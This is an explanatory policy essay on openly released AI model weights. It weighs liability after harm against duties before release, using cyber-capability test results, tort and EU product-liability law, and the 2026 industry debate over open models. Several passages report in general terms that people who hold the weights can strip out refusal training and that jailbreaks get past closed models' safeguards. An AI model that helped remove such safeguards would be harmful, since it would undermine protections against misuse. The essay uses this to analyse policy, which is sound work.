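# Accountability before harm for openly released AI models

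## What open release is, and what accountability before harm means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and offer their models, known as closed models, as an online service. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights, usually on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Open release has spread capable AI cheaply to companies and universities around the world. It also means developers can no longer control their models, which makes the models hard to regulate. Lawmakers have to decide whether developers should have duties before they publish, such as testing, documentation, an outside audit or official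 approval, or should be held responsible only after someone is harmed.

Training a large model takes enormous amounts of data and computation, and produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has about 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Few organisations could afford to produce such files, but copying them costs almost nothing.

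Openly released models are also fairly cheap to change. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new material to change its behavior. Harvey, an American legal AI company, did this with Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3. It spent about two months training the model in some 1,750 simulated legal work settings, 吴 (2026) reported in *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The resulting model, Tenet, fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model, or builds a product on it, is a downstream developer.

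### From closed service to open source

Release is a matter of degree. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of access. At one end, a company keeps the model for itself. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, listed Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased in May 2026. Further along, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Claude Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic, is an ordinary commercial closed model. Anyone who pays can send it requests, but Anthropic can refuse a customer.

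Past that point the weights are public, though sometimes with restrictions. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as open weights with restricted use. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the model's training data and specific training methods as undisclosed. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has made Olmo 3's weights, training code and training data all public.

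Only that last kind of release is fully open source, but people use the term for nearly everything with downloadable weights. People's Daily concedes in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody outside the company can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data, but the weights are enough to repurpose it. People worried about misuse will therefore care mainly about the weights. Those who want to know how a model was made will learn little more from GLM-5.2 than from a closed model's published documentation.

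### What the developer gives up

After launching a closed model, the developer can still update its filters, monitor how people use it, cut off accounts or shut it down entirely. Zhang draws the important line at the release of the weights, because the developer then loses all of these controls at once.

The developer cannot recall a model it has published. It can remove the files from its own page and issue a better version, but other people can keep their copies and pass them on indefinitely. The same is true when the release is unintended. Meta could not get LLaMA's weights back after they leaked in 2023. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as evidence of how little such terms can enforce.

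The developer also cannot see what people do with the model once they run it on their own computers. But a model of 3 trillion weights will not fit on a laptop, so most people reach it through a host, which is a platform or cloud company that stores models or runs them for others. People's Daily reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in one week of November 2026 on OpenRouter, a single platform that gives access to many models. A host can monitor such traffic if it chooses, but someone with bad intentions and enough hardware does not need a host.

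Finally, people can remove the safeguards that the developer built into the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, describes this problem in its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Monitoring and filtering depend on control over access, so a developer cannot impose them on every copy. Every copy does include the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Safeguards barely slowed the institute's tests of recent open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through fine-tuning that looked harmless, and standard evaluations often missed the change. Jailbreaks can bypass closed models' safeguards too, but the developers can fix a weakness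 for every user at once.

Defenders of open release mostly don't dispute this, but they value the same properties. AISI itself notes that a company can host an open model privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it because the provider cannot change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. A hospital with confidential records is better served by a model whose use the maker cannot observe. The two camps disagree about how to weigh these benefits against the loss of control, and whether rules could reduce the danger without destroying the benefits.

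### Four questions and a timeline

Much of the disagreement over open models comes from people using "accountability" to mean different things. The term becomes definite when we specify who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. Suppose a fraudster uses a model that one company trained, a second fine-tuned and a third hosted. The fraudster or any of the three companies might have to answer to a court, a regulator or public opinion. They might have to answer for the victim's loss, or for a test that somebody skipped a year earlier. The consequence might be damages, a fine, a blocked release or embarrassment.

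The developer of a closed model often fills several of these roles, since it trains the model, runs it and sees who uses it. Open release divides the roles among different parties, and each may well shift responsibility to the next. Voluntary promises do not solve this problem. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues observed that one company could judge a model too dangerous for open release while another published an equivalent one with minimal evaluation. They also observed that outsiders could not verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks, which are written procedures for finding and reducing severe risks.

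An ex ante duty is an obligation that someone must meet before release, or at least before harm occurs. Ex post liability is responsibility that a court or regulator imposes after harm. The table shows where each falls in the life of an open-weight model.

| Stage | Who can act | What a rule could require or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Filtering of dangerous training data; records of how training went |
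| Testing | Developer, outside evaluator, regulator | Tests, a safety framework, an audit, approval |
| Hosted launch, weights still private | Developer | Monitoring of use; delay or cancellation of the weight release |
| Weight release | Developer, host | Documentation; terms of use; checks before a host lists the files |
| Adaptation | Downstream developer | Tests and documentation of the altered model |
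| Use | Host, user | Monitoring of hosted copies; limits on what users may do |
| After harm | Court, regulator | Damages, fines, criminal penalties |

Every row except the last can carry ex ante duties, but the developer's power to prevent harm is almost entirely in the rows above the weight release. Some developers have begun to use the time before release by holding back the weights, which keeps the model in effect closed. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held the weights back for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

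Whether developers use the interval well is harder to establish. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Yet the hosted model scored 64% on a composite index of cyber skills, against 41% for Kimi K3, according to scores Franzen collected from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The cut may have kept the model's score lower than it would otherwise have been, but readers cannot tell without an independent comparison.

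Public testing by governments has tended to come after a model's weights are released, which nobody can undo. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, gives the model's release date as 16 June 2026 and is itself dated 8 July. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public. Such tests can warn defenders and inform the next decision, but they come too late to affect the release they describe.

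### Open-weight models in late 2026

The strongest open-weight model is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on a general index of ability at its hosted launch. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53, and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But by 4 December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same firm's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

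Kimi K3's nearest open rivals are largely Chinese as well. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 alongside it. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the preceding year, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in presenting the country's models favourably, but the figure comes from the American platform's own data. Download counts also don't show how many people use the models.

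Part of the explanation is a shortage of computing power. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough machines to meet demand. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, pointed out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. The developer can still earn money from its hosted service and from fine-tuning for clients. There is also a national strategy. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing seeks dominance through worldwide adoption and so favours models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. Hedlin notes that American developers of open models, by contrast, report trouble raising capital because investors doubt the economics of a product whose central component is free.

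Chinese policy could change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech praised openness but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. In October a proposal for new export controls alarmed foreign users, but The Straits Times, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interpreted it as showing that Beijing could stop open releases and saw no sign that it was about to. Regulators elsewhere already face a difficulty, because a European or American authority can reach hosts and downstream developers on its own territory far more easily than a company in Beijing.

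The lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities. In a July analysis, UK AISI estimated the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it suspects that its methods slightly understate what open models can do.

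Other estimates fall in much the same range but disagree about whether open models lag more in cyber capability or in general ability. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber capability but placed its general ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the model was closer to the frontier in hacking than in most other areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the opposite, with a general lag of four months in May 2026 and a cyber lag of six to seven months in October. Epoch AI had estimated a general lag of about three months in October 2025, so its figures don't support the common belief that the overall gap is steadily closing. CAISI and Epoch AI used different tests and, in part, different models, and a difference of two or three months is probably too small for such methods to measure reliably.

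In July, UK AISI declined to predict whether open models would match the gains in cyber capability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made that spring. Those gains were among the largest it had ever seen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, answers much of that question. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Moonshot's open model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. Neither model completed the hardest simulation. AISI judges that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, but open models have become more capable as closed ones have. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release. By the end of November, anyone with the hardware could download a model that performs about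 as well as a later Mythos model on those three tests.

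## Liability after harm compared with duties before release

The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful long before anything goes wrong. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to test the model, and no official needs to tell it which tests to run. Economists have long asked when that incentive is enough. The classic answer comes from Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. On this account, the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things:

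- who knows more about the risk, the people who create it or a public authority
- whether those who cause the harm could pay for all of it
- how likely they are to escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Shavell thought existing law broadly followed these lines. Courts deal with most everyday accidents, while regulators directly constrain many hazards to health and the environment. Open-weight models don't fit neatly into either group, because the same release can lead to both a botched legal memo and an attack on a hospital's network.

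### Who knows the risk

Developers generally know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. A regulator that writes a particular test into law may pick the wrong one, or one that is out of date within a year. A law firm that adapts an open model also knows more about how it uses the model than the original developer or the government does.

But developers do not fully know what their models can do, and open release widens this gap. The law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a little fine-tuning or added software can make a model much better at a task. People may discover the most effective ways to draw out a dangerous ability only after release, when the developer of an open model can no longer respond.

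Liability can also discourage developers from learning about risks. A company that investigates a risk and records what it finds creates evidence that it knew about the risk, which a plaintiff can use to seek punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing in AI, because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do.

Liability also gives developers a reason to test carefully. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts judge negligence by what practice would have been reasonable, not just by what is common in the industry. Voluntary standards can therefore carry legal weight, and a developer that follows them has a better defence. But careful testing also produces evidence that can be used against the developer. A company that expects bad results may prefer not to test, and only a mandatory test removes that option.

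### Whether the developer can pay

Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion harm. A $5 million precaution, such as filtering the training data and retesting, would cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm to society would fall by $80 million, from $100 million to $20 million. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability would fall by only $400,000, from $500,000 to $100,000. If it cares only about money, it will skip the precaution.

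Now suppose the same developer could cause a $20 million harm, which it can afford to pay for, and the precaution cuts the chance of that harm from 50% to 10%. The precaution would save society $8 million on average. If victims always trace the harm to the developer, the developer saves the same amount and takes the precaution. If they trace it only 30% of the time, the developer saves $2.4 million and doesn't take it.

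| Harm | Chance without and with precaution | Society saves | Chance that victims trace the harm | Developer saves | Is liability enough to justify spending $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1%, 0.2% | $80 million | 100% | $0.4 million | No |
| $20 million | 50%, 10% | $8 million | 100% | $8 million | Yes |
| $20 million | 50%, 10% | $8 million | 30% | $2.4 million | No |

For the $10 billion harm, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $625 million in assets. For the $20 million harm, it would pay for itself only if victims could trace the harm to the developer at least 62.5% of the time.

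These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays whenever its model causes harm. The rule that clearly applies to American AI developers today is negligence, under which they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Negligence makes precaution somewhat more attractive, because a careful developer avoids liability altogether. If the $5 million precaution counted as reasonable care, it would save the developer $500,000 in the $10 billion case and $3 million in the case where victims trace the harm 30% of the time, both less than the precaution costs.

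Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason, and gives an example with larger numbers. A developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can spend $10 million on safety and leave a 1% risk, $50 million and leave 0.5%, or $200 million and leave 0.1%. Under strict liability, it wouldn't move from the cheapest option to the middle one, because that would cost $40 million and reduce its expected liability by only $25 million. Under negligence, the same move could save it $50 million if courts considered the middle option adequate. But $50 million is the most that any increase in safety spending could save it, so negligence would not induce it to choose the $200 million option, even though that would cut society's expected loss by a further $800 million.

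Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a risk-based premium makes a company pay for expected losses in advance, even if it could never cover the losses themselves. For the $10 billion harm, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it, so the $50 million developer could afford to release the model only if it took the precaution. But an insurer would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.2% risk for an event that has never happened. A company that can't pay large claims also has little reason to insure against them, so the law would have to require the insurance, and that requirement would itself be a duty before release.

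Even a wealthy foreign developer may avoid paying damages. An American or European victim could win in court and still struggle to collect from a company whose assets are in China.

### Whether victims can find the developer

To recover damages, victims of a cyberattack usually have to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that this is harder with an open model than with one the developer runs on its own service, where it can keep logs. A developer can therefore lower its chance of being sued by releasing its model openly, even though that is riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a jury might find that publishing the weights was careless.

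Technical methods of tracing could improve. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites work that sorted 58 models into families with 94% accuracy from how they responded to small changes in their input. This could help investigators who seize an attacker's copy of a model, but it would help less when a victim's only evidence is the damage. Outputs can also be a poor guide to which model produced them. The same source cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both erred on one task, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

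Harm is much easier to trace when a known company sells a product built on an open model. If Harvey's legal model Tenet gave a law firm bad advice, the firm would know to blame Harvey.

### What each system costs to run

Courts act only when someone brings a case, whereas a regulator has to examine even releases that would never have hurt anyone. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) give the example of cutting down a tree in a garden, where the threat of a lawsuit costs less than requiring a permit for every tree. For air pollution, regulation costs less because it would be too expensive for each injured person to sue.

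Liability after harm suits most open models, because requiring official approval for each would be impractical. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Review before release is more practical for frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten American companies that build them, so a regulator could examine each company's releases fairly cheaply. Lawsuits after a cyberattack with thousands of victims, by contrast, could occupy courts in many countries for years.

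Liability looks adequate when a faulty product has an identifiable maker that can pay damages. It looks weakest when an anonymous person uses a downloaded model to cause mass harm, which is the danger that most worries critics of open release.

### Using both systems together

Society can use both liability and safety regulation. In a second paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) modelled a regulator that lacks full information and companies that may escape suit or be unable to pay. He found that neither system was always better and that using both was generally best. American drug makers already face both, since they must test a drug before the Food and Drug Administration will license it, and patients can still sue them afterwards.

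The economists who used the tree example found a separate reason for combining the two, in a paper with the same title as Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990). Companies often can't predict how much care a court will demand. Let C(x) be the cost of a level of care x, and A(x) the expected harm at that level. The best level of care for society minimises C(x) + A(x). Under negligence, a company pays for the harm only if a court finds its care inadequate. If R(x) is the probability of that finding, the company minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x) instead.

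An uncertain legal standard has two opposing effects on how much a company spends on care. The company may escape paying for the harm, which tempts it to spend less than society would want. But more care also improves its chances in court, which gives it a reason to spend more. Companies may take too much care when the standard is fairly predictable, because a little more care can then greatly improve those chances. They take too little when the standard is very uncertain, because a little more care barely changes the chances. The 1987 version gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology with an uncertain standard. AI development is probably another, since courts have hardly begun to define reasonable care for it.

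A minimum safety standard can correct the shortfall. According to the paper, lawmakers should set this standard below the level they would choose if there were no liability, because the threat of being sued already leads people to take some care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later showed that the original argument needed one further, mild assumption.

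Not all duties on open models should be light. Kolstad and colleagues left bankruptcy and escape from suit out of their model, and they state that the standard should return to its full level where there is no chance of a judgment. Anonymous misuse of downloaded weights often leaves almost no chance of one. A sensible law might therefore require modest testing for harms that victims can trace to a solvent developer, and much more testing for catastrophic misuse.

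### Suing over released weights

In the United States, people can already sue AI developers under tort law, the general law of compensation for injury. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no statute exempts software from tort law. Section 230, which protects websites from suits over what their users post, doesn't cover software in general.

Scholars disagree about whether openly released AI systems should be exempt from liability. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that they shouldn't, because giving something valuable to the public does not excuse carelessness in making it. He compares the exemption to the discredited doctrine that charities were immune from suit. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems to encourage their growth, even though openness may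 increase misuse. Few of the strongest open-weight models would qualify for Wu's exemption, because most come from companies that keep their training data private.

The larger obstacle for plaintiffs is causation. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. When a criminal has used the model, the developer can argue that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves the developer of liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that this defence fails if the later act was within the scope of the risk that the developer created. A company that publishes a model with strong hacking abilities, knowing that users can remove its safeguards, could hardly call hacking unforeseeable. However, *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that no developer can predict the specific output that leads to a specific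 injury, and that a general ability to foresee harm does not settle how a court should divide the blame.

Courts also limit liability for policy reasons. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. But Ramakrishnan rejects the view, apparently common in parts of the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. It is unclear when courts will hold developers of open models liable. The early American suits that the article cites concern hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI.

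A victim may need to prove more than carelessness. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim must also show that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps by leading the developer to cancel the release. Judges sometimes relax such requirements. In cases about missing warnings, for instance, many presume that the victim would have heeded one. The developer of an open model can also argue that the attacker could have downloaded someone else's model.

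The law tends to shift responsibility towards whoever changed the model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model for medical diagnosis, and a patient is harmed. The university may properly be liable, but the original developer should not be unless it had reason to expect the carelessness. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) similarly concludes that, under German criminal law, liability for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse shifts mainly to whoever last modified the model. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, finds that the EU is moving in this direction, while China's rules have no specific method for assigning responsibility after fine-tuning.

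Liability after harm works well for universities and companies. But the person who removes a model's safeguards may also be the criminal, and the victim may be unable to find them or collect damages.

### The European product rules

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. American courts have not settled whether it applies to AI models. Ramakrishnan expects that even if it does, it will not cover many open releases, because no one sold the model commercially.

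The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the directive shifts the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proof too difficult, which helps people suing over a model that nobody can fully explain. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was also meant to make it easier for victims to prove their case, but the EU never adopted it, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts.

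The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting software on a public repository does not by itself count as commercial, but charging for it does. Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute, looks like a good candidate for the exemption. Moonshot is a harder case because it publishes its weights for free but sells access to the same models. A court could treat the free release as non-commercial or as a way of promoting the paid service. Models with restrictive licences may not count as free and open-source.

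A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product remains liable for the product. According to Gomes, those who deploy modified models are also liable under the directive. This liability gives a business that adapts a free model a good reason to test it, but does little about criminals who use the model directly. The directive compensates only individuals and excludes damage to property used solely for business, so a company could not use it to recover the cost of an attack on its network. The victim must still show a defect, which is difficult when the model did what the attacker asked.

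### The case against duties before release

Many defenders of open release accept that liability has gaps but think regulation would do more damage. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they have confident evidence of serious harm. It cites expert disagreement about loss of control over AI and uncertainty about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. It also argues that even the best models at the time gave bad actors only a negligible advantage.

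Since August 2025, UK AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro have made it harder to call AI's hacking capability speculative, although success in a simulation doesn't show how much damage will follow. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan recommended tort law as the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan says that they are now emerging and calls for legal duties to investigate and reduce risks, with independent parties checking the work.

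Waiting for evidence before requiring tests is also a problem, because tests are one of the main ways to get that evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard reducing uncertainty as arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. The commentary in AI Frontiers would still accept outside evaluation before release if necessary, with the results going to bodies such as CAISI and a written explanation of the decision to publish. It mainly objects to rules that prevent publication.

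Blocking a useful release could be a great loss, because a ban on an original model would also prevent all later work based on it. By mid-2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. A regulator may pay little attention to this loss, because people rarely complain about products that never existed. The burden of testing depends on how long it takes. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 did not stop anyone from eventually using the model, but a review of many months could make an open model obsolete before its release.

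Liability can also keep useful products off the market, as Ramakrishnan thinks it probably has with vaccines. According to AI Frontiers, vague liability may hurt open developers more than closed ones, because open developers have no control over their models after release and courts may judge them by the practices of closed companies. Developers could find a clear list of required tests easier to accept than the risk of an unpredictable jury, especially if completing the tests counted as evidence of reasonable care.

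Another objection is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers. A $5 million testing programme would cost the developer in the worked example a tenth of its assets, but would take only half a percent of a $1 billion annual research budget. Such rules could drive out all but the largest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this by applying duties only to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. This threshold would exempt start-ups and be simpler to administer than one based on the computation used to train each model.

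But the companies below the threshold are often those least able to pay for a disaster, so the law would exempt them from advance duties where liability is weakest. This matters little if only very large spenders can build dangerous models, but it would matter a lot if smaller companies learned to build them cheaply or added dangerous abilities to someone else's open model.

No test will catch every harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* emphasises that some harms emerge only when people use a system, and argues for more attention to remedies after harm occurs. That is a good reason to keep liability alongside testing, but remedies depend on someone still being able to act. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, cited in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), observed that when an AI system is difficult to control after its development, harm is harder to limit, but the development is no harder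 to regulate.

### Liability shields and the argument from control

Liability has political support. Senator Josh Hawley called for it in 2026, and the draft SAFE AI Act has liability clauses. Other proposals would reduce liability in exchange for safety work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give participating developers a safe harbour from tort suits over users' misuse of their models. Developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of the models, and under statutes such as consumer protection law. A weaker version would presume that a participating developer was not at fault, but let a plaintiff prove otherwise.

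Shielding developers of open models from lawsuits would change little in cases where anonymous misuse already makes suing them nearly impossible. The public might benefit if developers had to meet serious safety standards to earn that protection. But if the standards were weak, developers could gain immunity for doing little, and victims with good claims could no longer sue.

The framework also suggests limiting the shield to smaller harms, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. This would keep large companies answerable for disasters, but it would do little to deter a developer with $50 million, which would be shielded from claims it could pay and remain liable for those it couldn't. Ramakrishnan instead suggests using liability to encourage outside scrutiny. A developer that caused harm without hiring independent evaluators would owe extra damages, and after a catastrophe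 its directors could be personally liable. But Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes could replace regulation.

These proposals reflect a disagreement about who should answer for a model that many parties handle. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A host controls what it tells users about a model's origin and which files it checks. A company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach, and whether a person must approve its actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and notes that the project isn't responsible for a fraudulent site merely because someone built it with Drupal's code. But it is responsible for how it handles security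 flaws in that code.

If responsibility follows control, an open developer's responsibility is greatest just before release, when it alone decides whether to give up control permanently by publishing the weights. Some people might conclude from the same principle only that responsibility ends at release because control does, but that overlooks the developer's decision to give up control.

Buytaert accepts duties before release but would rarely let a government block publication. The government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just send users to another country or website. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed the threshold for catastrophic harm, but expected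 that one eventually would.

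## Whether openness is itself a safeguard

Some defenders of open release think that publishing a model's weights makes AI safer, so a law that discourages publication would defeat its own purpose. They have four main arguments: outsiders can inspect the model, defenders get the same tools as attackers, competition stops a few companies from holding all the power, and users can run a fixed version without trusting a vendor. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the others, and each has different implications for regulation.

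### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies and organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the group.

The signers concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they deny that closed models are inherently safe. Attackers can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a failure in one affects many people at once. The signers say openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power,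 invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models.

The 25 original signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, the security firm CrowdStrike and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined to sign. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI on the other side of the debate. Amazon and SpaceX also signed later. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signers as of 3 August.

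The number of signatures shows how widely the industry depends on open models, but it is little evidence that the safety claims are true. Nvidia and Hugging Face have an interest in open models, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run them and Hugging Face hosts the files. Anthropic has an interest too, since closed labs stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models, as Axios pointed out.

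In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he rejected two of the letter's safety claims: that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely. The word "necessarily" is Amodei's, and the signers were more cautious in places. For example, they wrote that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models.

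Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Anthropic also supports tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published by the technology news site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while asking for nearly everything that would make good open models impossible. Masnick argues that if tests can catch dangerous capabilities, it doesn't matter how a model acquired them, so the crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hurt cheaper competitors. But Masnick overlooks Amodei's main fear, that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI. Testing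 models before release would not prevent that, because such a government could train a model in secret and never release it.

Masnick has a better case against mandatory testing, which could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford, and so protect them from smaller rivals. Masnick accepts that safety testing is important and that there are legitimate reasons to require it, but thinks vetting technologies in advance has usually worked badly.

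### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Anyone can test a closed model by sending it questions, but the answers may reveal little about the model itself. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed service usually surrounds the model with hidden instructions, filters and other software, so a researcher cannot tell which part produced an answer. With the weights, researchers can run the model by itself, see the probability it gives to each possible next word, and study its inner workings. Those probabilities could matter in medical diagnosis, for example, where a doctor needs to know how much confidence to place in the first suggestion. Researchers can ask a closed model how confident it is, but its answer may not match the probabilities it computed.

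Outsiders can also attack an open model as a criminal would, using the same public tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the benefits of open release. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in open models. But government testers at UK AISI have done much the same. They tested recent open models directly and learned how little the safeguards achieve.

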